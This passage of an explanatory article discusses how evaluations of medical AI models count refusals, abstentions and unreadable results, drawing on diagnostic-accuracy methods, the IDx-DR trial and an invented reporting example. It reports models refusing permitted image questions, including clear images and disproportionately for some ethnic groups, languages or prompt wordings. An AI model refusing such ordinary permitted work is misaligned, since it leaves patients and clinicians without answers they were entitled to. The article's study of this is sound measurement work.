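Without examples, Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers fell from 372 to 192 when it could abstain, and it abstained on 423 questions. If the option affected only those 423, the model lost 180 correct answers and avoided 243 wrong ones. The abstained questions were harder for it than average, but it would still have answered 43% of them correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing among five options. If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, abstaining would raise the score only if each wrong answer lost more than about 0.74 points.

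Qwen3-0.6B selected questions to skip only slightly better than random. It would have answered an estimated 23% of the skipped questions correctly, compared with 26% of all questions. This fits the pattern in the image study, where confidence was least informative in the areas where performance was weakest.

These estimates assume that adding the abstention option doesn't change the model's other answers, which may be false. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 54.0% to 41.0% when the researchers added the option and used a prompt without step-by-step reasoning, yet its recorded abstention rate was zero. Either the extra option changed its other answers or the researchers' program missed its abstentions. A recording problem is plausible because all four GPT models have a recorded abstention rate of zero in every condition, even with essential facts removed from the question. Without this assumption,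 the totals for Qwen2.5-7B show only that it would have correctly answered between 90 and 372 (21% to 88%) of the 423 questions it abstained on.

Machcha and colleagues also conclude that an abstain option raises a model's uncertainty far more than removing key facts does. They measure uncertainty by conformal prediction, which lists enough options to include the right answer at least 90% of the time, with a longer list meaning more uncertainty. But adding the abstain option increases the longest possible list from five options to six. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4.1-nano's list contained every option both with and without the abstain option, so its measured uncertainty rose from 5 to 6 only because there was one more option to list.

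In a small check of the Qwen models, human reviewers judged abstention appropriate for 38 of 49 questions with key facts removed. The models abstained on five of those 38, and on two of the other 11.

The researchers had recorded the probability of every option, so they could also have tested a confidence threshold on the same questions. In the run without an abstain option, they could have withheld Qwen2.5-7B's 423 least confident answers and checked whether this lost fewer right answers than the estimated 180.

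## How diagnostic test studies count unreadable results

Some medical tests also report their least certain results as inconclusive. *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a blood test for heart failure that measures the hormone BNP. A level below 167 nanograms per litre rules heart failure out, a level above 462 rules it in, and anything in between is inconclusive. Leaving out the inconclusive results raises the test's measured accuracy, but *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) points out that the higher figure applies only to patients outside the middle range.

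Other tests give no result for simpler reasons, such as a blurred scan or a contaminated urine sample. Medical researchers had to decide how to count these cases long before language models existed, and by 1987 Simel and colleagues had proposed giving them their own row in the results table.

### Sensitivity, specificity and a third row

A diagnostic accuracy study compares a test with a reference standard, the best available way to tell who has the disease. As in the brain MRI study, sensitivity is the share of people with the disease that the test gets right, and specificity is the share of healthy people it gets right. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct.

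Researchers usually calculate these figures from a 2×2 table, with positive and negative results in the rows and people with and without the disease in the columns. The 3×2 table adds a row for results that are neither positive nor negative. Shinkins and colleagues illustrate it with CT scans for bladder cancer:

| CT result | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
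| Negative | 8 | 497 |

The 111 inconclusive scans are 15% of the total. The next table shows how the results change depending on how these scans are counted. Some of its figures are calculated from the counts above.

| Treatment of the 111 inconclusive scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 94.2% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| All counted as positive | 94.6% | 83.0% | 57.9% |
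| All counted as negative | 87.8% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| All counted as wrong | 87.8% | 83.0% | 56.0% |

Leaving out inconclusive results makes CT look almost perfect. Shinkins and colleagues recommend choosing the rule that matches what doctors would do next. If CT replaced camera examination of the bladder as the usual first test, patients with either an inconclusive or a positive scan would need a camera examination. The second row therefore best describes that use of CT, and about four in ten of the patients sent for the examination would not have cancer.

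Medicine also has different names for two of the ratios used for AI models. Coverage is called "test yield", the share of results that are positive or negative, which is 85% here. Overall accuracy is called "effectiveness", the number of correct results divided by all results. It is 84% for these scans, compared with an accuracy of 99% when inconclusive results are excluded.

The third row can also contain diagnostic information. Of the patients with inconclusive scans, 9% had cancer, compared with 20% of all patients. An inconclusive scan was therefore some evidence against cancer, though 9% is still far too high for a doctor to ignore. This difference is visible only when the count of inconclusive results is split by disease.

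### Separating the kinds of inconclusive result

Simel and colleagues put all inconclusive results in one row of the results table. Shinkins and colleagues use that row only for valid inconclusive results, where the test worked properly but the answer fell between positive and negative. Repeating such a test should normally give another inconclusive result. They count invalid results, such as a contaminated sample or a scan that nobody can read, separately and report the causes.

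Researchers can often just repeat a test after an invalid result if the cause is unrelated to the disease. The bladder cancer researchers excluded five scans that failed for technical reasons, after finding no link between the failures and cancer. In a heart ultrasound study, however, heavy calcium deposits on a valve made some images unreadable, so excluding those images would have removed some of the most diseased valves.

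An AI model's abstention on a clear scan is like a valid inconclusive result. A filter's refusal or a cut-off reply is more like an invalid result, because neither contains a reading of the scan.

### Counting unreadable heart scans as errors

In 2012, Georg Schuetz, Peter Schlattmann and Marc Dewey used studies of coronary CT angiography, a scan for narrowed heart arteries, to test a stricter way of counting results. Their "intention to diagnose" approach counts every patient whom doctors meant to diagnose, including those with unreadable scans. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that an unreadable scan counts as a false negative if the reference standard shows disease and as a false positive if it doesn't. Every unreadable scan therefore counts as an error, just as every non-answer does in overall accuracy.

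Schütz's (2013) dissertation, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, summarizes the results. Of 120 eligible studies, only 26, with 2,298 patients, gave enough detail to calculate results both with and without counting unreadable scans as errors. Counting them as errors lowered the pooled sensitivity from 98.2% to 92.7%, so the share of diseased patients counted as missed rose from about 2% to 7%.

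*A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) analysed the same 26 studies with a slightly different statistical model. Sensitivity fell from 98.0% to 91.7% and specificity from 87.4% to 76.2%. The larger fall in specificity suggests that unreadable scans were more common among people without the disease (roughly 13%) than among people with it (roughly 6%).

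However, Ma and colleagues argue that the intention-to-diagnose approach makes tests look worse than they are. Suppose a scan's chance of being unreadable can depend on whether the patient has the disease, but not on whether the reading would have been right. The readable scans then give a fair estimate of sensitivity and specificity, and counting the unreadable ones as errors makes both estimates too low. In simulations with a true sensitivity of 70% and a tenth of the results missing at random, the intention-to-diagnose estimate of sensitivity was about 61%. Leaving out the missing results gave almost exactly 70%.

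That condition is doubtful for heart scans. Calcium in the artery walls often makes the scans hard to read, and a doctor forced to interpret a heavily calcified artery would probably make more mistakes than usual. Choe and colleagues raised the same doubt about AI models' abstentions.

The two sides also measure different things. Ma and colleagues estimate how accurate the scan would be if every image were readable. Intention-to-diagnose measures how often patients who have the scan get a correct result, and a patient with an unreadable scan gets none. But this method is too harsh as a description of what happens to patients, because no clinic would respond to unreadable scans by sending home everyone who has the disease and treating everyone who doesn't. Its result is best read as a lower bound, and *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*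 (2019) uses it as a worst case.

How a study counts unreadable results matters more when there are many of them. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* (2025), which covered candidates for heart valve replacement, 78 of 285 arteries were unreadable. Accuracy was 87% with these arteries excluded and 66% with them included. The published figures are consistent with counting each unreadable artery as diseased, which would have been correct for about eight of them. Counting all 78 as errors would have given an accuracy of about 63%.

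### What the reporting guidelines require

STARD, first published in 2003, is a checklist for papers on diagnostic accuracy. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) explains the current version, which defines indeterminate results as those that are neither positive nor negative. An AI model's refusals would fit this definition. Researchers must report how they handled indeterminate results and missing data, show in a diagram how participants moved through the study, and cross-tabulate the test results against the reference standard.

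The checklist doesn't specify how to count unreadable results, so a paper can exclude every unreadable scan and still meet the requirement on indeterminate results by reporting that it did so. But Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews of how well researchers followed the original STARD and found that only 400 of 1,156 studies (35%) had adequately reported whether there were inconclusive results.

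STARD-AI, a version for AI systems, followed in 2025. According to *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, its added AI items make it longer, but it does not give authors detailed instructions. Another guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, covers language models used in medicine, and some researchers publish a completed checklist with their results, as in *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*.

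### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR is an AI system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. It gives a result without a doctor reading the images. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized in any field of medicine.

The authorization rested partly on a 2017 trial at ten primary care practices, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Staff with no eye imaging experience took the photographs after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider images of the same eyes, and experts graded those images to provide the reference standard.

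The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes, of whom 892 completed it. Forty of them had no complete reference grading. Of the other 852, IDx-DR could not grade 33 because of poor image quality, which left 819 for the main analysis (96.1% coverage).

Abràmoff and colleagues also report that 10 of the 33 ungradable people had the disease, so their results can be recalculated under other rules:

| Treatment of the 33 ungradable people | Sensitivity | Specificity |
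|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 89.5% (556 of 621) |
| Counted as positive | 88.0% (183 of 208) | 86.3% (556 of 644) |
| Counted as errors | 83.2% (173 of 208) | 86.3% (556 of 644) |

The study's headline specificity is slightly higher, at 90.7%, because the researchers adjusted for having deliberately recruited extra high-risk patients.

To succeed, the trial had to show that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. If the 33 excluded people are counted as errors, the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is about 77%, so IDx-DR would still have passed.

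The study's worst-case analysis covers only the 40 people without a reference grading. It assumes that IDx-DR was wrong about all of them, which lowers sensitivity to 80.7% and implies about 16 extra missed cases. Also counting the 10 ungradable people with disease as missed cases would lower sensitivity to about 77%, with a confidence interval extending below 75%. This assumption is very pessimistic, but it shows that a worst case covering only one kind of missing result can be too mild.

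The people left out also differed from those in the main analysis. Of the 73 people in the two excluded groups combined, 48% had a lens that was clouded or that the graders could not assess, compared with 10% of those analysed. Black participants made up 47% of the excluded people and 28% of the others. The study reports no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of those two shares gives a P value of about 0.001. The published accuracy was therefore measured in a group with clearer eyes and a smaller share of Black patients than the group that came for screening.

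Retries raised coverage from about 62% on a single attempt to 96%. Staff could submit photographs up to three times, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and try up to three more times. Of the people who got a result, 64.7% got it on the first attempt and 23.6% only after the drops. GPT-4V's coverage in the PathChat comparison also depended on retries, but there the researchers only sent the same query again, whereas each retry in the eye trial gave the system a new and possibly better photograph.

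### Eye screening in Thailand

Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used a Google system to detect diabetic eye disease for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). The fieldwork took place in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, in partnership with the Ministry of Public Health, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The researchers found that social and environmental conditions at the clinics affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work, effects that an accuracy figure from a set of clean photographs would not reflect.

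When a system cannot grade a photograph, a nurse has to take another one or send the patient elsewhere. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study within a national screening programme, lists ungradable images among the reasons for referral, along with eye disease and poor vision. Of 7,651 patients, 2,412 (31.5%) received a referral for one of these reasons. That total combines patients who probably had a disease with those whose photographs were unusable, so it does not show how many extra visits the unusable photographs caused.

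In the IDx-DR trial, the system flagged 238 people as having the disease. If a clinic also referred the 33 people with ungradable photographs, it would make 271 referrals, about 14% more. Ten of the 33 would turn out to have the disease, so the visit would be worthwhile for them, but the other 23 would make the trip only because their photographs were poor.

### Where refusals differ from blurred images

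A patient gets no reading when a photograph is too blurred to read or when a chatbot refuses to discuss it. Counting both cases as failures measures how useful a system is, but not how well it reads images.

A blurred image lacks some of the detail needed for a diagnosis, and a cataract that blurs one photograph will probably blur the next one too. But an image that a model refuses may be clear. PathChat, for example, did about as well on the tissue images that GPT-4V refused as on the others.

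A company can also change its refusal policy with a software update, as Anthropic did when it retrained Claude Fable 5's biology filter. In the IDx-DR trial, an outside contractor locked the software before the first patient enrolled and kept the manufacturer away from it until the data were final, so the 96.1% coverage applies to one fixed version. Researchers who test a commercial chatbot rarely have that protection, and its refusal rate could change during their study.

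Leaving out refusals can be easier to defend than leaving out blurred images. If a filter blocks images for reasons unrelated to how hard they are to read, Ma and colleagues' condition may hold, and attempted accuracy could be a fair estimate of the model's reading ability. As with Choe and colleagues' estimates, the estimate fails if the filter blocks every image of a certain kind.

Abstentions are closer to the image-quality check in IDx-DR, since a model may decline because a scan is too poor to interpret. But the model's threshold for abstaining can depend on arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed in the two InternVL3-8B runs.

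## What a results table should report

Under the medical reporting guidelines, researchers should account for unreadable results but can choose how to count them. For a vision-language model, two short tables give readers enough information to redo the count under a different rule. The first is filled in here for an invented model tested on whether disease is present in each of 400 images, 100 of them with disease.

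| | With disease | Without disease | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Correct | 54 | 202 | 256 |
| Wrong | 6 | 58 | 64 |
| Refused | 28 | 20 | 48 |
| Abstained | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Unusable | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Coverage | 60% | 86.7% | 80% |
| Attempted accuracy | 90.0% (79.9% to 95.3%) | 77.7% (72.2% to 82.3%) | 80.0% (75.3% to 84.0%) |
| Overall accuracy | 54.0% (44.3% to 63.4%) | 67.3% (61.8% to 72.4%) | 64.0% (59.2% to 68.6%) |
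| Accuracy bounds | 54.0% to 94.0% | 67.3% to 80.7% | 64.0% to 84.0% |

Accuracy in the first column is the model's sensitivity, and accuracy in the second is its specificity. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals calculated with Wilson's method, which Okonkwo and colleagues also used for Claude Fable 5.

The second table describes how the researchers ran the test.

| Entry | Invented test |
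|---|---|
| Matched-item comparison | On the 310 images that both models answered, this model got 248 right (80.0%) and a rival 251 (81.0%) |
| Retry rule | Up to two more attempts after a refusal; 284 images answered on the first attempt |
| Prompt | Full text, including whether the model may decline, plus the output limit |
| Model version | Exact identifier returned with each reply, and the dates of the test |
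| Access route | Programming interface, with fallback to another model turned off |

### What each entry is for

The counts come first because a reader can calculate the ratios from them. If a table omits the counts, the reader has to infer them from rounded percentages, as with several of Fable 5's scores.

The three kinds of non-answer need separate rows because they have different remedies. The 48 refusals might disappear if the company changed its filter. A higher output limit might be enough to fix the 8 unusable replies. Only the 24 abstentions reflect the model's uncertainty about an image.

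Splitting the results by disease status shows that the model declined 40% of the diseased images and only 13% of the healthy ones. This raises the score that the model has to beat. Always answering "no disease" would be right on 75% of all the images, but on 81.3% of the images the model answered, because 260 of those 320 were healthy. The model's attempted accuracy of 80% is therefore slightly worse than that constant answer, although it looks like an improvement when compared with 75%.

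A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which images were included in the test, and the bounds account only for missing answers. A cautious reader can combine them by taking the low end of the interval around the lower bound (64%) and the high end of the interval around the upper bound (84%), which gives a range of 59.2% to 87.3%. If the test includes several images per patient, the intervals will be too narrow unless they account for that.

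In the matched-item comparison, the rival model answered 380 images and got 285 right, an attempted accuracy of 75%. That is five points lower than the first model's, but on the images both models answered, the rival scored one point higher. Its lower attempted accuracy comes mostly from the 70 images that only it attempted, of which it got 34 right.

The retry rule matters because coverage on the first attempt was 71%, not 80%. The access route matters because an app may pass a blocked question to another model, as Anthropic's apps did with Fable 5. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to report the model version. The team logged the model identifier for each of 25,380 calls, all made between March 5 and 8, 2026. One identifier, gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, includes a date, but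 the other two, claude-sonnet-4-6 and gemini-2.5-flash, do not, so a later reader also needs the call dates.

Researchers can also publish a file with one row per image, giving the model's reply and how they classified it. Anyone could then run a matched-item comparison with a model released after the test.

### Which figures to use for which decision

If the model works unaided and nobody reads the images it declines, the relevant figures are those calculated over all images. Of 100 patients with disease, 54 get a correct result, 6 are told they are healthy and 40 get no reading. The 90% sensitivity among answered cases would badly mislead a clinic planning to use the model this way.

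If a radiologist reads the declined images, the clinic needs the coverage and the errors among the answered images. Suppose the radiologist detects 95% of disease and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients, and does equally well on the images that the model declined:

| | Radiologist reads all 400 | Model reads 320, radiologist reads 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients missed | 5 | 8 |
| False alarms | 30 | 62 |
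| Images the radiologist reads | 400 | 80 |

The arrangement saves the radiologist 80% of the reading, but it misses three more patients and doubles the false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a false alarm. Overall accuracy would be the wrong measure here because it counts all 80 declined images as errors, even though the radiologist reads 74 of them correctly.

To measure capability, meaning how well the model can read images when it does answer, researchers need the bounds and the matched-item comparison. They can also estimate it roughly by assuming that, among diseased and healthy patients separately, the model would have been as accurate on the declined images as on the answered ones. It would then have scored 80.8% over the full set. This assumption is more plausible for a filter's refusals than for abstentions.

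### How evaluators detect refusals

To produce these counts, someone must first decide which replies are refusals. The easiest evidence is a stop code, a label that the company's interface attaches to a blocked reply. Without stop codes, Okonkwo and colleagues would have missed all 1,115 of Fable 5's refusals on the rare-disease benchmark, because those replies contained no text for a phrase search to find. But stop codes don't flag replies in which the model declines in ordinary prose.

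Evaluators identify refusals with a keyword list, a trained classifier, another language model as judge, or human reviewers. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) cautions that classifiers trained on general data may not recognize how a particular application declines to answer.

Keyword lists miss many refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, compared three detection methods with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. The methods were a keyword list, GPT-4o as a judge, and a smaller model trained to detect refusals. People identified 94 refusals. The keyword list, with 31 phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", found 53 of them and wrongly flagged about 4 other replies. The trained model found 87 and wrongly flagged about 13. The refusal rate was 47% by the human labels, but would have been about 29% by the keyword list and 50% by the trained model.

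In the invented test, a keyword list with the same success rate would find only 27 of the 48 refusals. The other 21 would count as wrong answers, and attempted accuracy would fall from 80% to 75.1%. Overall accuracy would stay at 64%, because a refusal scores nothing whether or not the list detects it. Attempted accuracy therefore depends on how well the method detects refusals.

The gap was smaller in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where phrase matching agreed with people on 90.0% of replies and a trained classifier agreed with them on 96.3%. People disagreed with each other about replies that asked for clarification, admitted a limitation before giving partial help, or corrected the premise of the question. Disagreement about the last kind is a problem for tests of medical models, because MedVIGIL rewards correcting a false premise.

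Hedged answers cause classification errors in both directions. "There may be a small effusion, but I cannot rule out an artefact" is ordinary language for a radiologist, but a keyword program could discard it as a refusal because it contains "I cannot", even if there is an effusion. A reply that describes the lungs at length without committing to a diagnosis may pass as an answer.

People also find partial refusals hard to classify. For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators sorted 500 samples into refusals, partial refusals and compliant replies. Their agreement was 97.2% for refusals but only 48.6% for partial refusals. A single overall agreement figure can hide this difference if most of the sample is plain refusals, as it was there.

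A language model can also label the reason for a refusal, which is needed to tell refusals from abstentions. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a judge model matched human labels for the type of response on 95% of 100 replies and for the stated reason on 93.5% of the 77 that did not comply. Neither the judge nor the human labelers found any hedging in those 77 replies, so the comparison did not measure how well the judge labels hedging.

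Evaluators should check a sample of both the replies they classified as answers and those they classified as refusals, then test whether the doubtful cases change the results. In *The Alignment Veto*, a study of survey questions, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) repeated their main comparison without the refusals that a human-validated screen had flagged, and the result became slightly stronger.

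### Small changes in wording

McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (April 2026) showed in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* how much these counts depend on the prompt. They tested four small open models on brain tumours, pneumonia, skin cancer and breast cancer, with 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. They asked about every image in six ways, with and without the instruction "Answer in one word". The models always output their most likely next word, so the differences come from the prompts, not from random variation between runs.

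GPT-5.1 sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and refused, because keyword rules had missed too much. Under its instructions, evenly hedged answers counted as refusals, so the "refused" figures below include abstentions.

The table shows Gemma's results on the 100 chest X-rays with the one-word instruction. The accuracies are calculated from the published counts.

| Question to Gemma | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Attempted accuracy | Overall accuracy |
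|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A) Pneumonia B) No pneumonia | 56 | 38 | 6 | 59.6% | 56% |
| A) No pneumonia B) Pneumonia | 52 | 47 | 1 | 52.5% | 52% |
| Is this image normal? | 56 | 44 | 0 | 56.0% | 56% |
| Is this image abnormal? | 51 | 39 | 10 | 56.7% | 51% |
| Does it contain pneumonia? (with a list of signs) | 41 | 14 | 45 | 74.5% | 41% |
| Does it contain pneumonia? | 15 | 1 | 84 | 93.8% | 15% |

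The plainest question gives the highest attempted accuracy and the lowest overall accuracy. A researcher who used only that question and left out the refusals could report that Gemma is 94% accurate at detecting pneumonia, based on 16 X-rays.

The one-word instruction affects different models in opposite ways. These are the results for the same plain question, given as correct / wrong / refused:

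| | Free reply | One-word reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 50 / 50 / 0 | 15 / 1 / 84 |
| MedGemma | 0 / 0 / 100 | 72 / 27 / 1 |
| LLaVA | 0 / 0 / 100 | 64 / 36 / 0 |
| LLaVA-Med | 52 / 48 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |

MedGemma appears useless and Gemma appears to answer readily when replies are free-form, but when replies are limited to one word, MedGemma answers almost everything and Gemma almost nothing. Gemma's answers were of little use even when it gave them, because its published scores are consistent with answering "yes" to every X-ray.

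Averaged over all four diseases and six questions, the instruction cut MedGemma's refusals from 38% to 1% and LLaVA's from 72% to 0%. LLaVA's correct answers rose from 17% to 58% of the total, which McLaughlin and colleagues treat as a large improvement, but its wrong answers also rose, from 11% to 42%. Only about 57% of the extra answers were correct, and random guessing would be right half the time, so the instruction mostly turned refusals into something close to guesses.

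Wording can also change a model's answers when it doesn't refuse any questions. MedGemma got 56 X-rays right when "Pneumonia" was option A and 75 when it was option B, with no refusals in either case. In an example from *PSF-Med* (2026), MedGemma answered "Yes" when asked whether an X-ray showed a pneumothorax and "No" when asked about "radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung", which is another name for the same condition.

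A single prompt is therefore a weak basis for ranking models. Researchers can choose several reasonable wordings before the test, run them all, and report the ranges of coverage and both accuracies. If they adjust the wording until a model stops refusing, they should use images that aren't in the test and put the same effort into each model's prompt.

### Refusals by group and condition

An average refusal rate can be low even when one kind of patient or image accounts for most of the refusals. Saravi and colleagues gave 705 panoramic dental X-rays to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They sent each image to each model 12 times, changing only the patient's stated race and sex or leaving them out. The models could mark a case as "unable to determine". Gemini and Claude never did, and GPT-5.4 did in 227 of 8,460 calls (2.7%).

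GPT-5.4's rate did not differ detectably by race (P = 0.78) or sex (P > 0.99). It did differ by the main problem that experts had marked on the X-ray:

| Main problem marked | Share of calls GPT-5.4 declined |
|---|---|
| None | 14.2% |
| Impacted tooth | 5.9% |
| Periapical lesion (at the root tip) | 4.7% |
| Caries (tooth decay) | 1.6% |
| Deep caries | 0.1% |

The 27 X-rays with no marked problem, some of which may be normal, made up 3.8% of the set but, by calculation, about a fifth of the non-answers. Leaving out the non-answers would therefore remove these X-rays far more often than X-rays showing decayed teeth. The rate for periapical lesions is less certain because it is based on only about 16 images.

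The study calls these replies refusals and attributes them to content policy in one place and to ambiguous images in another. The pattern supports the second explanation, which would make them abstentions. Declining may have been sensible, since the prompt always described a patient with tooth pain and these X-rays had no marked cause for it.

Refusals can also cluster by language. In *HealMed*, which uses only text questions, GPT-4o refused in only 16 of 3,600 replies overall. Eight refusals were in Zulu, six in Swahili, and one each in Chinese and Thai. None of the 400 English replies was a refusal, so an English-only test would have shown a refusal rate of zero. The count covers only replies that explicitly declined and gave no useful information, so including partial refusals could raise it.

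*VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) found much larger gaps in refusal rates with non-medical pictures of people. It tested six vision-language models on computer-generated images of people from five ethnic groups, using questions such as "Describe this person." Four models refused at most 2.2% of questions about any group. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of questions about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people. The gaps persisted with real photographs.

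Some of those refusals were reasonable, because four of the ten questions invited guesses about matters such as personality, but the gaps remained on questions about appearance and setting. Each version of the test had only ten images per group, so a few unusual images could have affected the rates. The same gaps may not exist for X-rays, which don't show faces. Photographs of skin conditions are closer to what Liao and colleagues tested.

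Attempted accuracy would not show a gap like this. If Qwen2-VL were right on 80% of the questions it answered for each group, its overall accuracy would still be 39% for Asian people and 52% for Black people. A results table should therefore give coverage and the number of images for each group and condition, so that readers can see when a rate is based on very few images.

### When models hardly ever refuse

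Many current models rarely refuse. In *HealMed*, GPT-5.4 refused 2 of 3,600 questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Even 8 non-answers in 400 images would put the bounds on accuracy only two points apart, which is less than the uncertainty from the choice of images. When non-answers are this rare and not concentrated in one group, one sentence giving their number and how the researchers scored them could replace these tables.

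Researchers have to count non-answers to know whether they are rare, and earlier results are a poor guide. Fable 5 refused far more often than the two older Claude models that Okonkwo and colleagues tested. Gemma's refusals went from 0% to 84% when the researchers added four words to the prompt.

A refusal rate of zero can also be a bad sign. In the dental study, Gemini never declined, and it named an impacted tooth as the main diagnosis on 85.1% of the X-rays when the prompt listed race and sex as "not stated". Experts had marked impacted teeth on only 36.0%, so on at least 49% of the X-rays, Gemini diagnosed an impacted tooth where the experts had marked none. Claude, which also never declined, diagnosed deep caries on 82.0%, although the experts had marked it on 45.5%. Saravi and colleagues did not score the models' accuracy. The experts may have missed some problems, but probably not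 on a third to a half of the X-rays.
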